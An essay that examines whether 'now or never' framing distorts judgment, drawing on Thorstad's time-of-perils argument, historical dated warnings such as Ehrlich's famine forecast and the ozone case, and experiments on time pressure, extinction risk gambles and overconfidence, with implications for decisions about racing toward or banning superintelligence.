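Many arguments for a critical period assume that humanity will be safe once it gets through. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". *High risk, low reward* shows how much depends on this assumption (Thorstad, 2023).

If every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but the people saved also face more danger in every later century, and the two effects cancel out.

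The result changes if the danger soon ends. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1% per century, the action is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century however safe the world becomes afterward. Thorstad gives the analogy of someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should do a great deal to survive until Monday. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway.

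Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk enough. Four years before *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner published an economic model in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and more about survival, and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to underfund protection that benefits everyone.

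Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. His objections therefore don't refute the claims about superintelligence, but they show what their advocates need to establish. A two-year American lead would have to bring lasting safety, and a ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build the banned system. Otherwise this decade's decision is one of many that people will have to get right.

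### The record of dated warnings

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programs. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yield wheat, and food production grew faster than population. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia killed far fewer people than he had predicted. Ehrlich's defenders can't say that the world heeded him in time, since he had said it was too late. He also favored ending food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, including India, which could have caused the deaths he predicted. India was largely self-sufficient in grain within about a decade.

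The ozone warning was correct. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but countries didn't reach a global agreement until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Countries have since phased out nearly all production of the gases. Without controls, according to a NASA-led modeling study, two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The gases persist for decades, so the delay in controlling them is part of why recovery is taking so long.

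The year 2000 computer problem had a real deadline, because many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and only minor failures followed. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had fixed, so their experience doesn't show that all of the spending was unnecessary.

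Waiting was the harmful mistake in the first weeks of COVID-19. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but Britain did not lock down until 23 March. When infections double every three or four days, a week's wait multiplies them by three to five. The official British inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modeling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. Acting early would also have kept more options open, since the inquiry said that milder restrictions, if imposed sooner, might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

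Health officials had made the opposite mistake in 1976. After a swine flu outbreak at a US army base, they feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and persuaded President Ford to begin vaccinating the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but no pandemic came, and the government stopped the program after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralyzing disorder. The government could have met the manufacturing deadline by producing and storing the vaccine, then vaccinating people only if the virus spread.

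### Why a simple hit rate misleads

These cases don't show what percentage of last-chance claims are right, because people may prevent the disaster that a correct warning describes. Suppose 50 out of 100 warnings are correct, and people prevent the disaster in 40 of those 50 cases. Only ten disasters follow, so the warnings seem to have been right 10% of the time instead of 50%. It is more useful to estimate what would have happened without action, as the ozone models do, or to compare places that acted with places that didn't, as with the computer problem. Both methods leave room for error.

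The sample is also biased. People remember spectacular failures like Ehrlich's and disasters that someone predicted, but nobody keeps a list of the routine warnings that led to a repaired dam or a canceled project. Predictions of the end of the world can only be recorded as wrong, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. An essay on the AI apocalypse for Just Tech mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions with dates, and all those whose dates have passed were wrong. Secrecy makes strategic cases harder still to judge. In the race against a German atomic bomb, for example, the people issuing the warning could not see what their rival was doing.

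Sometimes a last chance passes without anyone noticing. Warming could commit an ice sheet to melting centuries before most of the ice has gone, so a year without disaster after a climate deadline neither disproves nor supports the deadline. If no observation could count against a claim for centuries, the claim needs strong evidence of some other kind.

### Do climate deadlines help?

Climate campaigners and officials have named many final deadlines. Rajendra Pachauri, then head of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, said in 2007 that action after 2012 would be too late. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and activists turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. Fossil fuel emissions have since reached new records, and 2024 was the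 first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than preindustrial times.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama and colleagues (2019) criticized this treatment of a conditional scenario as a threshold for catastrophe. The harm from warming increases gradually, so 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C and better than 1.7°C, and cutting emissions is still worthwhile after any date. They warned that people might give up once the deadline passed, or stop believing scientists if no visible catastrophe followed. They also warned that a sense of emergency might build support for risky measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

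Wilson and Orlove (2019), in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, reviewed related research and reached a similar but more qualified view. They expect crisis language to polarize people, especially when it gives them no hope or sense of what they can do. They also expect time pressure to change which options people consider, though the size and direction of the effects probably differ between individuals and organizations.

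Supporters of deadlines reply that people always put off a distant problem without a date to deal with nearer ones, and that a date lets them plan backward and hold governments to account. They can cite Britain, where ministers responded to the 2018 report by asking their official advisers when the country should reach net zero emissions. Parliament made the answer, 2050, law in June 2019, amid school strikes and mass protests. It is hard to say how much the "12 years" slogan contributed, but the legal target gave officials a date to work toward without implying that action in 2051 would be pointless.

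## What do deadlines and extreme stakes do to judgment in experiments?

Few experiments have tested last-chance framing as a whole. Most have varied either how long people have to decide or how much they could lose. Time limits usually make people's judgments worse, but they don't consistently make people bolder. The research on extreme stakes is newer and smaller, and participants in those studies mostly reacted too little to the largest dangers.

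### Deadlines with time to spare

A deadline can harm reasoning even when it leaves plenty of time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 French undergraduates 18 problems from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The students had either no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Twenty minutes is enough for almost anyone, and the untimed students took 12 on average. The 20-minute group still scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the untimed group, and their confidence in their answers was 0.39 standard deviations lower. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the 10-minute group, the gaps grew to 0.59 for scores and 0.69 for confidence.

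Few students ran out of time. Students with 20 minutes reached all but 0.2% of the problems, and students with 10 minutes reached all but about 2%. They hurried more than they needed to, starting with the first problem, and even the 10-minute group finished with two minutes left on average. Students with a time limit were also less accurate than untimed students who spent equally long on a problem, so spending less time doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy. They also used less effective strategies. A government told it has two years to make a decision that needs two months might similarly make a worse decision, though nobody has run that experiment.

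Time pressure also makes it harder to benefit from new information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 final-year medical students and clinicians answered 16 clinical questions, first from memory and then with a search engine for medical literature, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes per search. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% when people felt they had more than enough time, but only from 31% to 41% when they felt they had too little. Under high pressure, they were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

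This comparison relies on how much pressure people reported, and a hard question can make any time limit feel short, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, the effect matters when deciding whether to wait for more evidence, because a study that arrives just before a deadline may be less useful than its accuracy suggests if decision-makers have little time to use it.

In both experiments, confidence fell along with accuracy. People under pressure seemed to realize they were doing worse. If last-chance framing makes officials overconfident, the time limit alone is probably not the cause.

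### Urgency that changes nothing

Last-chance framing often adds urgent words without changing how much time is available. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of urgent messages separately from those of actual time limits. They had 226 American adults plan and trace routes on unfamiliar maps, with a promised bonus of 5 cents for each route. Some people had 35 minutes in all and others 25, and some had longer waits than others. On randomly chosen maps, everyone also saw the message "urgent, hurry up!!!", which did not change the time available. The messages raised people's stress and made them start drawing sooner, while the shorter limit and the longer waits did not raise stress.

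Urgency can also change what people choose to do. Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee tested this in *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), using choices between two small tasks. In one experiment, people could write a product review for three chocolates or another for five, and almost everyone chose five (Press Herald). When the researchers told a different group that the three-chocolate offer would expire in ten minutes and the five-chocolate offer in 24 hours, 31% chose the smaller reward. The deadline put nobody under real pressure, because the instructions said the job would take only three minutes (Government Executive, 2018). In another version, some people chose an "urgent" task that paid a $20 gift card over one that paid $25.

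Zhu and colleagues concluded from five experiments that people treat urgency as attractive in itself. They designed the experiments to rule out sensible reasons for doing urgent tasks first, such as that these tasks are easier, that they bring rewards sooner, or that people plan to do the important task afterward. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that the effect was stronger among people who felt generally busy and weaker when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice.

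Most people in the chocolate experiment still took the larger reward, and participants had little reason to think hard about two chocolates. But senior officials are very busy, and many of their choices are between something urgent and something that can wait. A funding request that lapses on Friday competes for their attention with a research program on verifying AI treaties that could start in any month. Officials may attend to whatever expires first, like the players who kept clicking on shrinking doors.

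A distant deadline can mislead people too. In a companion paper, Zhu and other colleagues gave people later deadlines for tasks such as planning a party or preparing for retirement. People judged the tasks harder and committed more time and money to them, even though the extra time had nothing to do with how hard the tasks were. The researchers argue that this can lead people to procrastinate or give up. The effect was smaller for people with experience of the task. So removing a deadline may not give people an accurate view of the problem.

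### Does time pressure make people take more risks?

Much of the research on this question uses a different kind of framing, which describes the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. Suppose a person starts with 60 yuan and can either gamble on keeping all of it or accept a sure result. An experimenter can describe the same sure result as "keep 15 yuan" or "lose 45 yuan", and people gamble more often when they hear the "lose" version.

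In Gong, Wang and colleagues' *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), a one-second limit made the framing effect far stronger. With no limit, 26 students chose the gamble 36% of the time when the sure option was described as a gain and 49% when it was described as a loss. With one second to decide, they chose it 11% and 85% of the time. Eye-tracking showed that the students looked at the options about half as many times under pressure. They also looked longer at the sure option than at the gamble, while with no limit they had looked longer at the gamble. This fits the idea that hurried people respond to the most obvious feature of a choice, here the word "keep" or "lose".

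There is reason to be cautious about the size of that result. The instructions differed between the two conditions ("consider carefully" in one, "as quickly as possible" in the other), and no money depended on the students' choices. In a second experiment with 24 students, the two options appeared half a second apart. Time pressure no longer strengthened the framing effect overall, and its influence depended on which option appeared first.

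Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a weaker form in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, a much larger project. They ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria, using real money. Some people had to choose within seven seconds, and others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled less often for gains and more often to avoid losses, with a difference of roughly 7 percentage points in both cases.

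One of the four experiments also included people who could answer whenever they liked. When facing losses, they gambled 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, while people who had to wait gambled 40%. So for losses, the enforced wait seems to have made people more cautious, and the time limit may have had no effect. An enforced wait may therefore help even people under no time pressure.

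By contrast, Martin Kocher and colleagues found in *Tempus Fugit* that time pressure made people more cautious about losses but did not change their choices about gains. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, also found more caution about losses among 40 students. When other students learned the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading them, time pressure did not change their risk-taking.

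| Study | Comparison | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchler and colleagues, four experiments | 7-second limit against an enforced wait | 61% against 67% | 53% against 46% |
| Gong and colleagues, first experiment | 1-second limit against none | 11% against 36% | 85% against 49% |
| *Tempus Fugit* | 4-second limit against none | No difference | Fewer under pressure |
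| Wegier and Spaniol, first experiment | High against low time pressure | 40% against 34% (may be chance) | 32% against 38% |

Reviews have not resolved the conflict. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* concludes that most studies find more risk-taking for gains under time pressure, a result that neither of the first two studies in the table found. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023) also reports more risky choices under high time pressure, in a simple gambling task. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled four decades of this research and found that the effects varied widely with the task and with how the outcomes were framed. Nobody can therefore predict from these experiments whether a hurried leader will be reckless or timid.

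The experiments agree more closely that urgency increases errors. *Under Pressure*, a small brain-imaging study, found that people who had to respond urgently accepted 17% of the gambles that would lose money on average, up from 13%, and 68% of the gambles that would make money, down from 76%. They were worse at telling good gambles from bad ones, but no more fond of risk. Kirchler and colleagues also found more random error in hurried choices. These errors matter more for strategy than a general taste for risk would, because a government considering an irreversible program first has to judge whether the program's expected value is positive.

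### The last bet of the day

Racetrack betting is a natural test of how people treat a final opportunity. Bettors put too much money on long shots, horses with little chance of winning. William McGlothlin found in 1956, from more than 9,000 California races, that they did so most in the last race of the day. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky cited this finding in 1979 to support prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to escape a loss. Most bettors are behind by the last race, and a small bet on a long shot could bring them back to even.

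In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010), Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers examined more than five million starts by horses in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bettors still overvalued long shots in general, but the bias was no longer noticeably stronger in the last race. Track data also can't show that any individual's betting changed, since the people who stay for the last race may differ from those who leave early.

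Craig McKenzie and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory in *Are Longshots Only for Losers?* (2016), where they could control whether people were winning or losing. They reported that people leaned toward long shots in a final bet even when they were ahead, so a wish to break even can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for a last-bet effect is mixed. If the effect exists, it is a good example of misleading finality because the last race ends only that day's betting, and the track will open again.

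### A game that can end for good

*Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) shows that taking more risks near the end can also be sensible. Players made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1 penny half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of causing "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Players who went extinct kept the money they had already won in the Keep version and lost it in the Lose version.

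Let *W* be everything the player would lose by going extinct on this turn, in pence. The safe lottery leaves the player with *W* + 0.5 on average. The risky lottery leaves *W* + 5 if the player survives, which has a 95% chance, so it is worth 0.95 × (*W* + 5). The best strategy is therefore to choose the risky lottery only when *W* is below 85.

In the Keep version, *W* is only what the player could still earn. It starts above 85 and shrinks as the turns run out, so the best strategy is to play safe for 56 turns and then take the risk on all of the last 44. Only 10% of players who do this survive, but the others lose little, because they have few turns left. In the Lose version, *W* also includes the player's savings. A player who never takes a risk can expect to earn about 50 pence in total, which is below 85, so the best strategy is to gamble early and become cautious as the savings grow.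 About 67% of players who follow this strategy survive.

The 157 participants grasped this difference surprisingly well. As the end approached, they took more risks in the Keep version and fewer in the Lose version. By the middle of the game, an estimated 47% of choices were risky in the Keep version and 10% in the Lose version. Survival in the Lose version was 57%, close enough to 67% that the difference may be due to chance. In the Keep version, 23% survived, more than twice as many as the best strategy implies, because players started gambling too early and then gambled too little once it was worthwhile.

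The calculation also shows how last-chance framing can make a large risk look acceptable. A government that expects to lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence first will think its *W* is small, like that of a Keep player on the final turn, and will accept a risk of extinction that it would otherwise refuse. If defeat would leave the country with much worth preserving, the government has reasoned correctly from too low an estimate of *W*. The players in the experiment could not make this mistake so easily, because they knew the odds and the number of turns, and nobody was trying to persuade them that the game was nearly over.

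A follow-up, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, let players pay to reduce their risk of extinction, which would take all their past and future earnings. The risk was 2.5%, 5% or 10% depending on the turn, and every 2 pence invested halved it for that turn. The first 2 pence therefore cut a 10% risk by 5 percentage points but a 2.5% risk by only 1.25 points, so it was worth spending if extinction would cost the player more than 40 pence in the first case or more than 160 pence in the second. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and they did not adjust their spending properly as the game went on. They went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

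### Dividing money among deadly risks

A society may face several dangers at once, any of which could end it. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one, which leads to some unintuitive conclusions.

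In one example, people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so their chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%, while the more impressive-looking change from 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. The 5-point gain helps more than the 40-point gain because it is a larger proportional improvement.

The best way to spend the money depends on each risk's current chance of survival divided by the amount that the whole budget would add to that chance. The first money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, money should go to both risks so that their ratios rise together.

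Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 10%, 30% and 60%. Spending the whole budget on one risk would add 20 percentage points for the first, or 30 for either of the others. Dividing each chance by its possible gain gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. The best plan puts three-quarters of the budget into the first risk, a quarter into the second and nothing into the third.

| Plan | First risk | Second risk | Third risk | Chance of surviving all three |
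|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Split evenly | 16.7% | 40% | 70% | 4.7% |
| Best plan | 25% | 37.5% | 60% | 5.6% |

The best plan ignores the third risk even though a dollar buys more percentage points there than on the first.

Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 2,072 Americans in two experiments, asking them to imagine heading an organization with $100 million to spend. On average, people divided the money too evenly. They put more money toward risks that could be reduced cheaply, but took far too little account of how deadly each risk already was. In a simple model of their choices, people in the first experiment gave the baseline chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight that the best plans required.

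Presenting the problems more clearly did not help in the second experiment. One group saw each problem in terms of the chance of survival instead of the chance of disaster. Another group also saw how many times larger each survival chance would become if the whole budget were spent on it, which is nearly all the information needed to find the best plan. Both groups divided the money much as before, and 59% of the second group failed a question that checked whether they were following the task. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labeled with its effect on the overall risk, so that they don't have to multiply.

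Extreme stakes may not have caused this mistake. People also spread retirement savings too evenly, and the experiments did not compare these risks with risks to something less valuable. Participants received a flat $3 however well they did. An even split is also a reasonable precaution for someone who distrusts the figures, and anyone should distrust estimates of the risk from AI. But the mathematics does show that it is wrong to give up on a danger just because the odds already look terrible, which is a common response to last-chance arguments. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people would almost certainly not survive superintelligence, that is a reason to spend more on the problem, as long as the spending can make a difference.

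### When a great deal depends on the result

Very large rewards can make people perform worse. For *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment in rural India, where a modest research budget could pay for very large prizes by local standards. They had 87 people play six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. Someone in the 400-rupee group who did very well at every game would have earned nearly half of what an average villager spent in a year. That group performed worst, while the 40-rupee group did about as well as the 4-rupee group.

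The effect depends on the task. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could earn up to $30 in one condition and up to $300 in another. The larger reward made them faster at tapping two keys, which takes only effort, but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to a given total. Choosing a strategy for AI resembles the second task more closely, though strategists may have weeks to think and a staff to help them, unlike the participants in these experiments.

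The number task had the same time limit for both prizes, so the experiment tested only the effect of prize size. Wegier and Spaniol mention a study of mathematical problem-solving that combined money, social pressure and an implicit time limit. Performance fell among people with a large working memory, who normally do best on such problems. Because the study applied the pressures together, it can't show which of them lowered performance, or whether together they had more effect than each would have had alone.

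### From students to heads of government

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and leaders may cope better. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* found that people differ widely in how well they decide under time pressure, and that cognitive ability helps predict who will do well. A career in politics or the military may select for that ability. But ability and training don't guarantee good decisions under pressure. Gonthier found that the ablest students sped up the most under a time limit, and the physicians and nurses in van der Vegt and colleagues' experiment showed much the same pattern as the medical students, though only 24 physicians and nurses took part.

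The deadlines are a bigger obstacle. They lasted from one second to about half an hour, while a government facing a closing window usually has weeks or years. We can learn little about such decisions from the one-second experiments. Gonthier's results and the mere urgency effect seem more relevant, because in both cases people had all the time they needed and the deadline still changed what they did. Those effects could plausibly appear when deadlines are months away, but that is a guess.

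None of these experiments combined a deadline with a threat of extinction, as last-chance claims about AI do. Researchers can test the combination cheaply on language models, but the results may not hold for people. Elga and colleagues propose a useful experiment with human participants. They suspect that when risks fall at different times, people may focus on the most imminent one regardless of its probability, but they could not test this because all the dangers in their own experiments had the same timing.

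## Does believing it is now or never make people overconfident?

Anyone who acts on a last-chance claim has judged how likely the plan is to work, how bad waiting would be, and how likely the opportunity is to close by a given date. People can be overconfident about any of these, even if they are pessimistic. For example, an official may be convinced that a rival will build superintelligence by 2029, that the rival's lead would be permanent, and that a crash program would prevent it. That view is gloomy, but the official may still be too certain about all three points.

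Overrating a plan makes delay look worse, as does exaggerating the harm of waiting or the certainty of the date, though the effect is less obvious. In the earlier example of a program that gains or loses 100, launching now is worth 200*p* − 100 if the chance of success is *p*. Waiting for a perfect study is worth 100*p*(1 − *q*), where *q* is again the chance that the option closes first. Waiting is therefore better when *q* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. A government that gives its program a 57% chance of success should wait unless the option is more than 75% likely to close. At 90%, it should wait only if the option is less than 11% likely to close. A government that is too sure of its plan sees little point in a study, so it may rush even if it has correctly judged how likely the option is to close.

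### Overconfidence without a deadline

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzes the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials. The 63,130 estimates come from surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, taken at four defense colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

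Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. They had relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were more often true, but their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

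Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Overconfidence was even greater in a smaller set of 2,546 forecasts, although that may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

The officials were also biased toward false positives, meaning they were especially prone to believe false statements. Their 90% judgments were off by 33 percentage points, while statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. To check that this didn't come from the wording of the questions, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions. Some estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across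 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

People who make a last-chance claim ask officials to confirm that the rival is close, that the window is closing, and that the program will work. If this bias applies, officials asked whether a window will close by 2029 will give a somewhat higher probability than their answer to the opposite question would imply. The excess averages about five percentage points per question, which could reverse only a close decision. The bias may do more damage when nobody considers the alternative. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that organizing the work around a single hypothesis may have made that mistake more likely.

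A lesson of about two minutes improved the officials' judgments. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read this. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. But even the trained group would have done better on average by answering 50% to everything, which gives a score of 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

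Advice to be less certain also helps only people who are overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Those analysts wrote real assessments about a region they specialized in, whereas the officials at the defense colleges gave quick answers on many subjects. Friedman accepts that the surveys measure intuition rather than considered judgment, but argues that first impressions influence later analysis and that leaders often have little else to rely on when time is short.

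The study shows that officials are overconfident even before anyone tells them that time is running out. It did not vary deadlines, so it cannot show that urgency causes overconfidence. A government that accepts a last-chance claim and then proves too sure of its plan might have been just as sure without the claim.

### Weighing a choice and carrying it out

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has a theory of how commitment could make people more confident. People who are still deciding whether to do something are in what he calls a deliberative mindset. They weigh both sides fairly evenly and judge their chances realistically. Once they have decided and are planning when, where and how to act, they enter an implemental mindset, in which they pay less attention to side issues, give more weight to the advantages of their choice and become more optimistic. This shift probably helps people finish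 what they start. Each mindset also carries over to unrelated tasks, which lets psychologists measure its effects.

In a 1989 experiment, Gollwitzer and Kinney had people try to turn on a light by pressing a button or leaving it alone, but the light came on at random. When it came on 75% of the time, people who had just planned a personal project tended to believe they were controlling it, while people who had just weighed an unresolved personal problem did not.

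In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) tested whether the same thing happens with more familiar risks. Some college students listed the likely consequences of a decision they had not yet made, such as whether to end a relationship. Others listed five steps toward a goal they had already chosen, and when, where and how they would take each one. All then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they and the average student were to suffer various misfortunes. The table gives participants' total rating for the average student minus their total for themselves, so a higher number means they felt safer relative to their peers.

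| Misfortunes | Weighing a decision | Neither task | Planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, five events | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.71 |
| Second study, four controllable events | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 |
| Second study, four uncontrollable events | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 |

Planning made students feel safer, while weighing a decision left them about as optimistic as students who had done neither task. The effect was largest for misfortunes that people think they can control, such as divorce or a drinking problem. Differences in mood did not explain it. Both studies were small. The students who did neither task also answered together in a classroom, while the others took part individually, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

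*Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017) corrected this problem in a close replication with 114 German high school students. The comparison group now took part in the same setting and searched a Czech text for the letter "m". Planners were again more optimistic about their own risks than people weighing a decision. In a second experiment, planners took more risks when pumping up a virtual balloon that gained value with each pump but could burst and wipe out the money.

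Keller and Gollwitzer also review other researchers' results, which are mixed. Weinstein and Lyon found that people who had decided to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas, thought themselves more at risk than people who were undecided. Keller and Gollwitzer object that deciding to do something is different from planning how to do it. Hügelschäfer and Achtziger found that planning made women take more risks in hypothetical gambles and men fewer. Rahn and colleagues found no difference in risk-taking.

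More confidence isn't always a mistake. Psychology Today, describing an experiment by Hügelschäfer and Achtziger, noted that a change of mindset can turn underconfidence into realism as well as realism into overconfidence. A little more confidence might have helped the Canadian analysts, but most of Friedman's officials would have done worse with it.

Planners also expect to finish sooner, which matters when time is short. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, people in the implemental mindset predicted they would complete their personal goals sooner. The first study had 151 participants. A second study, with 78, found the effect only under some conditions. A government that believes it has two years to complete a program might similarly convince itself, once it starts planning, that two years will be enough.

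### The Rubicon theory of war

Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *Crossing the Rubicon*, apply Gollwitzer's distinction to war. They name their theory after the river Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, which made war with Rome inevitable. They ask why, in many wars from 1914 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, people became more confident of victory as the fighting drew near, even though a war's approach does not in itself make it easier to win.

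Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders who believe war is imminent stop weighing whether to fight and start planning how to fight. This puts them in an implemental mindset, so they overrate their chances, choose riskier plans and resist turning back even when circumstances change. If both sides adopt this mindset, each underestimates the other. Johnson and Tierney therefore advise governments to make war plans well before a crisis. They suggest that the Iraq War might have been less costly if Washington had used a 1999 plan that called for 400,000 troops. They expect similar effects in other areas of politics, so believing it is "now or never" might affect a decision about AI in much the same way.

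The theory assumes that a sense of imminence ends deliberation, but the mindset experiments don't test that. Their participants entered the implemental mindset because they had already chosen a goal and the experimenters had them plan it. Nobody told them that time was running out. A leader who expects a war may not have decided anything yet, and might weigh the options even more carefully. People waiting for news they cannot affect, such as exam grades, tend to become more pessimistic as it approaches. If imminence does raise confidence, it may do so only when people have something to plan. Last-chance claims about AI usually include a proposed program or ban to plan, and officials may start working out the details before anyone has properly decided on it.

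There is better evidence that planning raises confidence. But the experiments mostly measured how students compared their own risks with those of their peers, which is very different from estimating whether a national policy will work. The participants also planned alone for less than an hour, whereas a government can plan for months and involve hundreds of people, some of whom will discover obstacles that nobody saw at the start.

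Even if leaders become more confident, this may not change their decisions much. Keller and Gollwitzer cite a meta-analysis of attempts to make people more aware of various risks. On average, successful attempts raised people's sense of risk by 0.75 standard deviations but reduced their risky behavior by only 0.25. The balloon experiment suggests the mindsets can affect behavior too, but the gambling results show that they don't do so reliably.

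The historical pattern could also arise without any change of mindset. Leaders who lose confidence during a crisis are more likely to back down, so their crises tend not to become wars. Most leaders who do go to war will therefore be those who stayed confident or grew more so. To test the theory fairly, historians would have to include crises that ended peacefully. They would also have to rely on private records, because leaders who have committed to a war have good reason to sound confident in public.

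American planners were far too confident that they could stabilize Iraq after the invasion, and Johnson and Tierney point out that officials sidelined skeptics once they had decided to invade. That fits their theory, but the officials Friedman studied were also badly overconfident, and they were not planning a war. To show that the decision to invade made the planners more overconfident, we would need evidence that the same people had been less confident before it.

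The Rubicon theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A more direct test would build on the earlier example of two officials with the same file. Researchers would give the same file to a large group, tell a random half that this was the last budget that could matter, and compare how likely each half thought the program was to succeed.

### Acting despite poor odds

The experiments on time limits are evidence against a simple link between urgency and confidence. The students Gonthier tested became less sure of their answers under a time limit, even when they had time to spare. This doesn't contradict the Rubicon theory, because doubting one's own answers is different from doubting a plan. An official under pressure might distrust their own analysis but still be very confident in a program someone else designed.

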